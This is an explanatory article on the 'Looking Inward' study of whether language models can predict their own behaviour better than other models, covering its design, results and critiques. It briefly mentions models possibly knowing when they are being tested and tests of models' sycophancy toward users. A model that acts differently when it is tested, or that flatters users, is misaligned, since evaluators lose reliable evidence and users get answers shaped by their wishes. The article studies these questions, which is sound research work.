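# "Looking Inward": the 2024 experiment on whether language models can introspect

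## What the paper asked and how its test works

*Looking Inward*, by Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues (2024), tests whether a large language model knows anything about itself that it did not get from its training data. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions. In the main experiment, two models tried to predict the behaviour of one of them. The model predicting itself did better, by about 17 percentage points when Meta's Llama 3 70B was compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The authors took this as evidence of a simple kind of introspection.

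Chatbots readily tell users who made them, what they are good at and what they would do in some situation, but all of these answers could come from training data. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), a study of identity errors, describes models that claim to be some other model when a user asks who they are. It also describes models that present another service's links or documentation as their own, and traces this to training data full of references to popular services. A correct answer is hardly better evidence of introspection, because a model that gives its right name probably got it from training or from the instructions its developer places before the conversation. Checking whether a self-report is true therefore doesn't show where it came from.

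"Looking Inward" gets round this by using a second model as an outside observer. On their conference poster, Binder and colleagues illustrate the idea with Bob, who watches what Alice does, but only Alice can tell that she is thinking about polar bears. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning access to information about oneself that an outside observer with the same data lacks. If the second model studies the first one's behaviour closely and still predicts it less well than the first model does, the first may have something like privileged access.

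Binder (UC San Diego and Stanford) and Chua (of the research group Truthful AI) contributed equally. The last of the nine authors is Owain Evans, of Truthful AI and UC Berkeley, and the others include researchers at Anthropic, Eleos AI and Scale AI. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv on 17 October 2024. A summary, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* (2024), went up the next day on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where many AI safety researchers publish. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The authors hoped that people might one day simply ask a model about its beliefs and goals. They also worried about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. By August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had called their comparison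 "the standard test" for privileged access, though it found no such access in its own setting.

### The 2022 precursor

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried a version of the same comparison in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models at Anthropic to output the probability that they could answer a given trivia question correctly. On trivia the larger models were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities closely matched how often they answered correctly. But Kadavath and colleagues noted that such a model might only have learned which questions are hard in general, in which case its probabilities would carry no information about that model in particular.

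To separate the two possibilities, "Looking Inward" used two models, A and B, with the same architecture and size but different training text. Copies of each were then fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. One copy of A learned from a record of which questions A gets right, and another learned from the same kind of record for B. Two copies of B were trained on the same two records. If self-knowledge plays a part, each model should predict which questions it gets right better than the other model can.

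This held for B but not for A. Kadavath and colleagues scored how well the predictions separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The copy of B scored 0.872 when predicting B, and the copy of A scored 0.846. Both scored 0.863 when predicting A. Kadavath and colleagues called the results "mixed but encouraging", which seems about right. B may have been a somewhat better starting point for this sort of training, which would hide a small advantage for A's copy in predicting A and exaggerate the advantage of B's copy in predicting B.

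*Looking Inward* keeps the crossed design from Kadavath and colleagues' study, but tests predictions of what a model would say rather than whether it would get a question right. Binder and colleagues also use models from different companies, which differ far more than A and B did.

### The definition

In everyday use introspection takes in feelings, motives and conscious experience. The paper sets those aside. In the conference version, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) define introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that cannot be derived, logically or inductively, from its training data alone. (Some researchers want more than this: *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for explicit awareness of the model's own processing.) To get something measurable, they restate the definition with two models. M1 accesses a fact F by introspection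 if:

1. M1 correctly reports F when asked, and
2. a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and gets the same question, does not report F.

The test doesn't show how M1 arrives at F. It only gives inconclusive evidence against certain sources. Binder and colleagues note that M2's failure is informative but does not prove that nobody could derive F from the data. A better M2 might have succeeded.

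The paper's examples show what the definition excludes. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" is not an introspective fact, because M2 can do the same calculation. This is so even though the example closely resembles the questions in the experiment, where the model also has to work out an answer (here, 36) and then report a feature of it. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is a fact about the model when GPT-4o says it, but it probably isn't introspective either, because the fine-tuning data or the developer's instructions are likely to include it.

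The October 2024 version also gives the example "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". Whether this report is introspective depends on M1's training. If M1 received a lot of negative feedback on such problems, another model could reach the same conclusion from that feedback, but the report could be introspective if M1 received none.

The experiment uses facts about how M1 would respond to a given prompt, which anyone can check by giving M1 the prompt.

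### One item from start to finish

The researchers begin with an ordinary question, called the object-level prompt: "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji". The model answers "Togo". They deliberately chose a question with no right answer because they wanted prompts that different models answer differently. If the question were the capital of France, an outsider could predict "Paris" without knowing anything about the model. They record the answer at temperature 0, a setting at which the model gives its most likely output instead of sampling among several.

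Next they extract a behaviour property, which is some feature of the answer, in this case its second character, "o". Then, in a separate conversation that includes nothing from the first, they ask a hypothetical question: if the model were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji, what would be the second character of its response? The correct prediction is "o".

In training, the hypothetical question and its correct answer form one fine-tuning example. In testing, the researchers compare the model's prediction with the recorded behaviour. Self-prediction is M1 predicting its own behaviour, and cross-prediction is M2 predicting M1's behaviour after being trained on it. M2 gets the same question, still addressed to "you", but the correct answer is M1's. If M2 itself would have continued the list with "Kenya", "e" is still the wrong answer.

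Why ask for the second character and not simply for the country? Because a model could answer "what would your output be?" by ignoring the hypothetical wording and responding to the list of countries as usual. It would score well just by repeating its behaviour. Asking for a property forces an extra computation on top of the answer. (The authors' guess is that the model does this by self-simulation, computing the answer it would give and then reading off the property.)

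The model also has to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Otherwise it could write "Togo" and then pick out the second letter, which anyone with the transcript could do. Without writing the word, the model has to choose a country and find its second letter in one forward pass, the run of computation that produces the next piece of text. Binder and colleagues regard this as the stricter test. They also suspect that basic introspection doesn't depend on written reasoning, but they left that for later work.

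The order of training also matters. The researchers record Llama 70B's answers and fine-tune it on questions about them to produce M1. This training slightly changes the model's behaviour, so M1 may not answer every prompt as the original Llama did. The researchers then collect M1's own answers, train M2 on those, and score both models against M1's behaviour. M2 is therefore trained on exactly the behaviour it must predict, while M1 is trained on the answers of a slightly different model. If anything, this favours M2, which makes a win for M1 harder to dismiss.

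"Looking Inward" also tests both directions, with GPT-4o predicting Llama and Llama predicting GPT-4o. If each model predicts its own behavior better than the other does, greater general ability in one of them cannot explain both results. Only one direction strictly fits the definition, which requires M2, the model predicting the other, to be the stronger one. The reverse direction serves as a control. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 appear in other pairings.

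### The data and the baseline

Each model trained on roughly 30,000 examples, with M1 and M2 getting the same number and mix. The examples came from six datasets, and the researchers kept another six for testing. Grouped by kind, they are:

| Kind of question | Training datasets | Held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a sentence | Wikipedia | Stories |
| Continue a list | Countries, colours | Animals, English words |
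| Choose between two courses of action | Wealth-seeking, power-seeking | Short-term reward, survival instinct |
| Multiple-choice exam | ARC (school science) | MMLU (many subjects) |

The Togo item is a training item, and its counterpart in the test requires the next animal. Every held-out dataset closely resembles one used in training. The properties are the same in training and testing: the first, second or third character or word of the answer, whether it starts with a vowel, whether a number is even, whether the chosen option belongs to a given set, and whether the choice fits a description such as "wealth-seeking". A model trained on the second character of Wikipedia completions, for example, is tested on the second character of animal names. This rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show that a model could predict a new kind of property, nor was the test built to show that.

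Raw accuracy means little without a point of comparison. If a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, anyone who always guesses "even" is right 80% of the time. "Looking Inward" calls this score the most-common-answer baseline and computes it separately for each model, task and property. A model must beat it to pass. The baseline is fairly hard to beat on the held-out tasks because it uses the most frequent answer in the test itself, which neither M1 nor M2 has been told.

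Models without the special training refused about half of the hypothetical questions, often on the grounds that a language model cannot predict what it would have said. The researchers counted a refusal to predict as a wrong prediction and dropped items where the model gave no usable answer to the object-level prompt.

### Where the test and the definition part ways

Under the definition, M2 has all of M1's training data. In the experiment, M2 gets examples of M1's behaviour instead, because, as Binder and colleagues point out, training a new frontier model on a superset of another's data is often infeasible. They assume that the examples are roughly equivalent for this purpose. That seems reasonable for most items, and it may even favour M2, because thousands of examples of what M1 does are much more relevant than a mass of web text.

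Still, M1's original training data contains different information from M2's. Suppose M1's included a quiz in which Togo came after Fiji. M1 might answer "Togo" and predict "o" because of that quiz, while M2, which never saw it, guesses wrong. This would count as an advantage for M1 in the experiment, but the fact may not be introspective under the definition, since an M2 with the full training data could have found it there. M2's fine-tuning examples also give only the property of M1's answer, so M2 learns that the second character was "o" but never sees the word "Togo". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes M2 as an "equally informed external model", which is true of the fine-tuning examples but not of everything M1 learned before them.

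The word "derived" is also a problem, as a reader pointed out under the forum post. The entire model is in a sense derived from its training data, so any fact about its outputs is too, and nothing could satisfy the definition. Perhaps the authors meant that nobody could derive the fact quickly, for example without training a whole new model.

The authors replied that training data alone does not determine a model, because training also involves noise, including the random starting values of the network's weights (its adjustable numbers). They granted that someone with those starting values could in principle reproduce the model perfectly, given a large amount of time and computation. But M2, however capable, falls well short of that, and the definition depends only on whether M2 reports the fact.

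The point about randomness is correct but adds little to the definition. A fact is not introspective merely because it depends on a random outcome from before training began. The practical point is more useful, because it counts a fact as introspective if a capable rival model can't learn it with a realistic amount of effort. That standard is workable, though it makes introspection a matter of degree and dependent on the choice of rival.

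The published wording moved partway in this direction. In the October 2024 version, the opening question was whether models have knowledge of themselves "neither contained in their training data nor inferable from it". In the conference version, the last part became "nor easily inferred from it". However, its abstract still refers to knowledge "not contained in or inferable from training data", and its formal definition still includes "cannot be derived".

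## What the experiments found

Before comparing two models, Binder and colleagues tested whether a model could predict its own answers at all. Without special training, GPT-4o was right on 32.6% of the hypothetical questions, Llama 70B on 26.4% and GPT-3.5 on 16.3%. Always guessing the most common answer does about as well, and only GPT-4o did slightly better. After training on examples of their own behaviour, the three models reached 49.4%, 48.5% and 37.3%. These scores come from the six held-out datasets. Every model in the study dates from 2024 or earlier.

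The average near 50% combines results from very different questions. The table gives accuracy before and after training for seven of the properties. The paper uses "ethical stance" for questions such as whether the choice was wealth-seeking, and "among options" for whether the choice was in a given set.

| Property | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Llama 70B before | Llama 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
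| First word | 41.5% | 63.2% | 28.4% | 67.3% |
| Third word | 7.4% | 8.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% | 19.1% | 47.6% |
| Even or odd | 40.4% | 60.7% | 57.7% | 63.2% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% | 51.2% | 64.0% |
| Ethical stance | 78.0% | 86.8% | 60.4% | 72.7% |
| Among options | 77.5% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 89.3% |

The last four properties each have only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. The biggest gains are for the first word and the second character, where a random guess is much less likely to be right.

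Part of the improvement comes from the trained models answering more often, since the untrained models refused many questions and refusals counted as errors. This probably explains why GPT-4o scored only 40.4% on "even or odd", where guessing would score about 50%. The rise from 32.6% to 49.4% therefore reflects both better prediction and fewer refusals, and the averages don't separate the two. The comparisons between trained models don't have this problem, because trained models of both kinds nearly always answer.

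A reader commenting on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* found the accuracy surprisingly low, arguing that a model with access to itself could run the question internally and get nearly everything right. Binder replied that models do much better when they only have to reproduce their answer, and that the hard part is also extracting a property of it without writing it down. OpenAI's models also vary slightly from run to run even at temperature 0, so a model with perfect self-knowledge would still fall short of 100%. This seems like a fair reply, but it means the accuracy figures measure skill at things like spelling as well as any access the model has to its own answer.

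### Each model against the other

The main experiment compares two predictors of the same target. For Llama 70B and GPT-4o, the results on held-out datasets were:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Llama beat GPT-4o by 16.7 points at predicting Llama's behavior, an advantage that "Looking Inward" highlights as 17 points. GPT-4o beat Llama by 12.8 points at predicting GPT-4o's behavior.

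Llama beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behavior, but did much worse than GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o's. Greater capability couldn't explain the first result, since GPT-4o is generally the more capable model, but a difference in training could. The researchers fine-tuned Llama through a company called Fireworks, with a method that trains a small set of added weights, and GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. The second result is evidence against this explanation, because if the Fireworks training had worked better and made Llama good at predicting any model, Llama should also have beaten GPT-4o at predicting GPT-4o.

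If one model is a better predictor overall, that should widen one of the two gaps and shrink the other. If its extra skill adds the same amount to both of its scores, averaging the gaps cancels it out and leaves an advantage of about 15 points for self-prediction. It also doesn't matter if one model is easier to predict than the other, because each gap compares two predictors of the same target.

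GPT-4 shows much the same pattern. It predicted itself with 48.6% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it with 34.9% accuracy. The researchers trained GPT-4 on only some of the other models to save computation. For all three of these models, the advantage holds across most datasets and properties, and also on new prompts from the datasets used in training.

GPT-3.5 was the exception, with an advantage of 0.8 percentage points, which Binder and colleagues describe as very small but statistically significant (p = 0.002). With this many test questions, chance in the choice of questions would rarely produce even so small a difference. But repeating the fine-tuning could also shift the result by about a point. Binder and colleagues dismiss a one-point gain on a different evaluation partly for this reason, and the same standard should apply here. On the datasets used in training, GPT-3.5 had no advantage.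 It seems best to treat the GPT-3.5 finding as a null result. According to Binder, the model could reproduce its own answers fairly well but struggled to extract properties from them.

The size of Llama's advantage is also somewhat uncertain. The main results put GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama at 31.8%, but a further experiment on the amount of training data, described below, puts it at 35.1% for what appears to be the same comparison. The second figure reduces the gap from about 17 points to about 13, and 17 is probably generous. Both gaps are much larger than GPT-3.5's 0.8 points, so the conclusion holds either way.

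### More data and a different pronoun

To test whether M2 just needed more examples to learn about an unfamiliar model, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on increasingly large datasets to predict Llama. Accuracy rose from 30.8% with 1,000 examples to 34.7% with 5,000 and 35.2% with 10,000, then stopped improving. With 30,000 examples it was 35.1%, still more than 13 points below Llama's accuracy at predicting itself. When GPT-4o predicted GPT-4, accuracy rose from 34.0% with 1,000 examples to 36.2% with 20,000 and stayed there.

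This is decent evidence that M2 isn't limited by the amount of data. It doesn't rule out that the kind of data matters, and M2 might have learned more from M1's full answers.

The reader who found the accuracy low also complained that the researchers had plotted no matching curve for self-prediction. Binder agreed, and said that in earlier, unreported experiments self-prediction had also levelled off after a certain number of examples. If so, both kinds of training produce most of their improvement early, and M1 ends up more accurate.

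The same reader raised an objection that seems more serious. The questions still say "you", so taken literally they are about M2 itself rather than the model it is meant to predict, and this could lower M2's score. Binder agreed at the time that this was possible. The team had assumed that enough fine-tuning would make the wording irrelevant, but hadn't tested it.

The researchers tested this objection for the conference version. They again trained GPT-4o to predict GPT-4, but with questions that referred to "another model" instead of "you". Its accuracy rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still far below GPT-4's 48.6% at predicting itself. They ran this control on GPT-4 but not on Llama, the source of the headline gap. Still, it's hard to see why the pronoun would matter much more for Llama, so the result mostly answers the objection.

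### Calibration

The scores so far concern only a model's most likely answer. Binder and colleagues also checked how well calibrated the predictions are across all the answers a model might give. Say a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If asked for the second character of its answer, a perfectly calibrated model would predict "a" 70% of the time, since "cat" and "bat" share that letter, and "e" 30% of the time.

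This test is useful because the fine-tuning examples contain only the most likely answer, recorded at temperature 0. If that answer was "cat", the examples would record its second character, "a", but not that "bear" had a 30% chance. A model that gets the proportions right must have obtained them from somewhere else.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, for both the ordinary and the hypothetical questions. They sampled at temperature 1, where each answer turns up in proportion to its probability. They then sorted the behaviours into bins by how often each occurred and compared the average actual frequency in each bin with the average predicted frequency. The mean absolute deviation is the average size of these differences in percentage points, so lower is better.

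On the second character of animal names, Llama's deviation was 23.0 without training and 8.7 after self-prediction training. Cross-prediction training brought it only to 21.3. The results for other properties are less uniform:

| Model and property | Untrained | Cross-trained | Self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, first word | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 70B, second character | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
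| Llama 70B, ethical stance | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 70B, among options | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, first word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o, second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o, ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o, among options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 |

GPT-4o's self-predictions were better calibrated on all four properties. Llama's were clearly better on the first word and the second character, but on "among options" they barely improved on the untrained model. On "ethical stance", self-trained Llama did worse than the cross-trained model (25.3 against 19.5) and no better than untrained Llama. This is only one of eight results, but it matters more than that suggests, because whether a model would choose the wealth-seeking option is much closer to what people would want to ask than a question about letters.

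The measure also averages within each bin before comparing, so a prediction that is too high on one prompt can cancel one that is too low on another. A low deviation means the frequencies are about right overall, but the predictions for individual prompts could still be far off.

"Looking Inward" also puts some weight on the finding that both models are well calibrated for their second and third most likely behaviours. For the second character, GPT-4o's deviation was 4.5 for the second most likely behaviour and 3.8 for the third, and Llama's were 3.5 and 3.4. But the probability of the second most likely behaviour can't exceed 1/2, and that of the third can't exceed 1/3, so there is less room for error. For GPT-4o's most likely behaviour the deviation was 22.1, which isn't good calibration.

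The critical reader on LessWrong also pointed out that in the calibration curves, GPT-4o's predictions for behaviours with a probability of 40% or less looked almost exactly the same before and after training. Binder accepted that the calibration was imperfect, but still found it notable that the models tracked alternatives absent from their training examples. Both points seem right. The first-word results in particular are hard to explain if the models learned only from their fine-tuning examples, but "calibrated" is too strong a word for the results as a whole.

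### Predicting changed behaviour

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed a model's behavior and checked whether its predictions about itself changed too. They took GPT-4o after self-prediction training and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary, non-hypothetical questions. The resulting model, which they call MC, also responded differently from before on many held-out prompts.

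They then asked MC hypothetical questions about the held-out prompts where its behaviour had changed. If self-prediction training had only taught GPT-4o a fixed set of facts about its habits, MC should still predict the old behaviour, since it had not been trained on the new answers to hypothetical questions. MC's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time, its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, and neither about 43% of the time. For GPT-4, 33.6% matched the new behaviour and 12.2% the old.

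The results are easiest to interpret for properties with two possible answers. The test includes only prompts where the behaviour changed, so a prediction that doesn't match the new behaviour must match the old, and random guessing would match each about 50% of the time. GPT-4o matched its new behaviour on 76.0% of the "ethical stance" questions and 66.4% of the "among options" questions. On the third character, it matched its new behaviour only slightly more often than its old behaviour (24.9% against 18.3%).

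Llama's results were mixed. On average, its predictions also matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour, by 30.4% to 19.5%, and on the first word by 47.7% to 12.6%. But on "among options" they matched the old behaviour 69.6% of the time and the new behaviour only 30.4%, as though the second round of training had not affected them. They also matched the old behaviour slightly more often on the third character.

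Fine-tuning might narrow the range of answers a model gives, which would make its new behaviour easier to guess. To control for this, the researchers rebalanced GPT-4o's test questions so that guessing the most common answer worked equally well for old and new behaviour. GPT-4o still predicted its new behaviour more accurately than its old behaviour, at 36.3% against 21.3%.

A bigger limitation is that this experiment has no M2, so it didn't measure how well an outside model would predict the change. The researchers argue that another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way, so MC's success suggests that it draws on something internal. That is plausible, but they call the evidence indirect. The effect is also fragile, because models trained on more than about 1,000 of Claude's answers began to lose the ability to predict themselves. Early tests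 suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the loss, but the researchers left these out to keep the experiment simple.

Later work on a different task gives the general idea some support. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of other, similar models. A trained model's explanations often fitted its own current behaviour better than the behaviour of the models it was learning to explain, even as its own behaviour shifted during training. This happened only while the explanations in the training data stayed close enough to the model's own behaviour.

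### Where the models failed

Accuracy fell quickly for characters and words later in the answer. After self-prediction training, Llama correctly predicted the first character of its answer 63.7% of the time, the second 47.7% and the third 30.0%. Its accuracy for words fell much more steeply, from 67.3% for the first to 12.2% for the second and about 6% for the third. GPT-4o did not beat the most-common-answer baseline on the third word either.

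In earlier experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict properties that depend on a longer stretch of their own output: the name of the main character in a story, the number of words in a response, and whether a film review would be positive, negative or neutral. Most models failed to beat the baseline. The researchers guess that the models would have to work out too much of the answer in a single forward pass.

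The researchers left these properties out of the main comparison, reasoning that if no model can predict a property, there is no way to tell which model has an advantage. This is reasonable, but it means the averages exclude some of the hardest properties.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could predict their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user. A model may change its answer when the user merely asks "Are you sure?". When asked whether they would be swayed like this, most models again failed to beat the baseline.

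Training on the main tasks didn't help with this kind of question either. Self-trained GPT-4o was not significantly better than untrained GPT-4o or a control model trained on similar tasks at detecting whether "Are you sure?" or a biased prompt would sway it. Their accuracies were all between 47% and 55%. It also wasn't better at predicting whether it would answer a question correctly, which Kadavath and colleagues had trained their models to do directly.

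## What could produce the advantage, and whether it is self-knowledge

Binder and colleagues compared what models predicted with what they did, but didn't look inside the networks. They guess that the mechanism is self-simulation, which they illustrate with the sentence opening "Near the summits of Mount", which the model would complete with "Fuji". If someone asks for the second character of that completion, the model has to answer "u" straight away, in one forward pass through a series of layers, each working on the results of the one before. They suggest that the earlier layers arrive at "Fuji", just as they would if the model were completing the sentence, and that later layers pick out the "u".

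The calibration results are some evidence for self-simulation. If a model works out its whole range of possible answers before reading off the property, that would explain why its predictions partly tracked answers missing from its training examples. Self-simulation would also explain the failures on long answers, but this is weaker evidence, because long answers are hard to predict by almost any method.

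Binder and colleagues also argue against some simpler explanations. If M1 followed a fixed rule, such as always repeating the last item in a list, M2 should have learned the rule from its examples and predicted M1 as well as M1 did. If M1 had memorised facts about itself beforehand, it should have predicted itself accurately even before the special training, but it didn't. GPT-4o complicates their case because they describe it as a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only some parts of the network. The hypothetical question might therefore miss the parts that would answer the original. They guess that different parts often give similar outputs, and Llama, which isn't a mixture-of-experts model, shows the same advantage.

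These arguments rule out alternatives to self-simulation but don't confirm it. Llama's weights are public, so someone could test the idea directly by finding where "Fuji" appears in the middle layers, replacing it with "Everest", and seeing whether the answer changes from "u" to "v". "Looking Inward" suggested studying the mechanism in open models like Llama, but left this to later work.

### The rephrasing objection

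When the authors presented the paper on LessWrong, one reader thought the result was obvious because the hypothetical question only rewords the original one. If someone fits a linear model and a logistic model (two standard statistical tools) to each half of a dataset, the two linear models may well resemble each other more than they resemble the logistic ones, but nobody would conclude that linear regression introspects. The authors replied that the advantage isn't automatic, because before the special training, GPT-3.5 predicted its own behaviour less well than Llama did.

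Another reader then suggested that the fine-tuning might teach the rephrasing. On this view, untrained models try to engage with "if you were asked" and get confused, while trained models learn to ignore it and treat "What would be the third letter of your response?" as "What is the third letter of the answer?". M1 then answers a two-step question, much as a model can name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton". It doesn't consider itself at all, but the answer it works out is usually the one it would give.

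The authors accepted much of this, including that the words "if you were asked" might not matter. But they pointed out that any capable model can work out who the president's mother was from facts in its training data. Those facts don't show which country M1 would name after Laos, Peru and Fiji, and M2 did poorly at such questions even after thousands of examples.

They also argued that a model could learn something about itself in this way. A person who imagines facing the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save several, may discover that they would pull the lever, and so learn something about their values. A model might likewise learn something specific about itself by working out whether it would recommend charging subscription fees, but not by working out what it would name as the capital of France.

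This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement a lot. In both self-simulation and rephrasing, the model works out an answer and then a property of that answer, so the two are nearly the same computation. They differ only in whether the model treats the answer as its own, which is hard to tell from its predictions.

The second reader wanted evidence that models can predict their behaviour from knowledge of their own traits. Someone who knows that they dislike violent films can predict that they would give a slasher film a bad review without composing the review in their head. A model that knows itself should be able to do the same, but the models in the experiment mostly couldn't predict the sentiment of their reviews. One of the authors answered that a trait like this shows up in behaviour, so another model with the same observations could learn it too. If so, passing the reader's test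 wouldn't show privileged access, even though knowing a model's traits is much more useful than knowing the second letter of its response.

### Whose behaviour did M2 predict?

The conference paper includes a grid that compares each model's predictions with the actual behaviour of every model in the study, including the cross-trained ones. Readers can use it to check whether M2 predicts M1 after training on M1's behaviour. The table shows how often each cross-trained model's predictions matched its own behaviour and how often they matched its target's (the self-trained version, as in the main experiment).

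| Cross-trained model | Target | Matches its own behaviour | Matches the target's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | 41% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 70B | 38% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | 46% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 70B | 42% | 32% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | 48% | 34% |
| Llama 70B | GPT-4o | 45% | 37% |

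All nine matched their own behaviour better than their target's. Some models are easier to predict than others, so these gaps alone could be misleading. But the grid also shows how well the other 16 models predict each cross-trained model. For the six based on GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama, no other model predicted the cross-trained model as well as it predicted itself.

This makes more sense if cross-prediction training mostly teaches a procedure (answer the question, then report a property of the answer), which M2 applies to its own answer, than if it mainly teaches M2 facts about M1. The training never rewarded M2 for predicting itself, except where the two models happened to agree. M2 does learn something about its target, but the gain is small. GPT-4o matched Llama's behaviour 32% of the time after training on Llama, compared with 27% after training on itself. The word "you" in the questions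 probably doesn't explain the result either, since changing it to "another model" barely helped GPT-4o predict GPT-4.

Both self-simulation and rephrasing would produce this pattern, so the grid can't distinguish between them. The pattern is good evidence that models can use their own answers when making predictions, since they did so even when the training favoured another model's answers. However, it also makes M2 a poor substitute for an outside observer. If M2 mostly reports what M2 would say, then much of the 17-point gap reflects how differently Llama and GPT-4o behave. An observer with no answers of its own, such as a classifier that learns only from M1's record, might predict M1 better than M2 does and shrink the gap.

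### The similarity objection

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Mahowald and Hu argue that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones. Every model is most similar to itself, so it should predict itself best even without special access. The advantage would count as introspection only if it were larger than similarity alone would produce.

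The grid gives this some support. A copy of Llama that had trained to predict GPT-3.5 matched the self-trained Llama's behaviour 35% of the time. GPT-4o matched it 32% of the time after training on 30,000 examples of Llama's behaviour, so starting out as the same model helped slightly more than that training did.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. Some of the OLMo models were near-twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. In the first experiment, the researchers used pairs of sentences S₁ and S₂, only one of which is grammatical, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is

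ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. For the second measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model about the sentences, for example which is better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. If model A can introspect, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect more closely than it tracks the ΔDirect of a near-twin B.

The researchers started with 1,048 sentence pairs and analysed the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, because introspection is hard to detect on pairs that every model gets right. In a second experiment, they asked models to choose between two possible next words, using 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words.

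Neither experiment found evidence of introspection. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they seem to have understood them, but the correlation between ΔMeta and ΔDirect never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. The correlation was higher for more similar pairs of models. Once the researchers accounted for similarity, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself, and nearly identical models did about as well. If anything, less similar models did slightly better than expected from their similarity.

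Song and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so this isn't a direct replication. Binder and colleagues also found little self-prediction without fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible. Models may need training before they can use whatever access they have. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

A more decisive experiment would combine the two designs by fine-tuning two near-twins to predict one of them and testing whether the target still predicts itself better. The 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues came fairly close, since its two models shared an architecture, but it found an advantage in only one direction. If a near-twin predicted M1 as well as M1 does, the predicted facts would not be introspective under the paper's definition. But M1 could still be simulating itself, since the near-twin would succeed by running almost the same computation.

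### Is privileged access enough?

In 2025, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed a definition of introspection that doesn't require privileged access. Under their definition, a model introspects if it accurately describes one of its internal states and that state helped cause the description. In their example, a model writes a short sentence about elephants and then judges from the sentence whether its sampling temperature is high or low.

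Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this counts too many cases as introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the report, but they haven't introspected.

They repeated the elephant test with two GPT and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. This time they sometimes asked for a "factual" or "crazy" sentence, and sometimes replaced the elephants with unicorns or murlocs, creatures from World of Warcraft. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did when shown the same prompt and sentence.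 The models were apparently judging how creative the sentence looked.

Song and colleagues require introspection to be more reliable than any third-party method that uses the same amount of computation or less. They cite the self-prediction result as evidence of privileged access in larger, fine-tuned models, but it's doubtful that the result meets their standard. A third party who can query M1 could give it the original prompt and read the second character of its answer. That takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, and it would be right nearly every time, whereas self-prediction is right about half the time. M1 has an advantage only over observers who can't give it the original prompt.

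Jack Lindsey of Anthropic raises a different problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey accepts that a model predicts its own behavior better than other models can, and attributes this to privileged access to its own learned abstractions. But because the predictions concern what a model would do, Lindsey prefers to call the ability self-modelling or self-simulation, and would reserve "introspection" for access to a model's internal states. Lindsey also finds the definition in *Looking Inward* too weak because it doesn't exclude a model that learns about itself by reading its own output. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but the experiment does exclude such learning, since the model can't see its original answer or write anything before predicting.

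Lindsey also requires an introspective report to come from an internal representation of the state. A researcher could stimulate the neurons that make a model more likely to say "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because the stimulation made that word more likely. The report would be accurate and caused by the state it describes, but the model need not have represented that state before writing the word.

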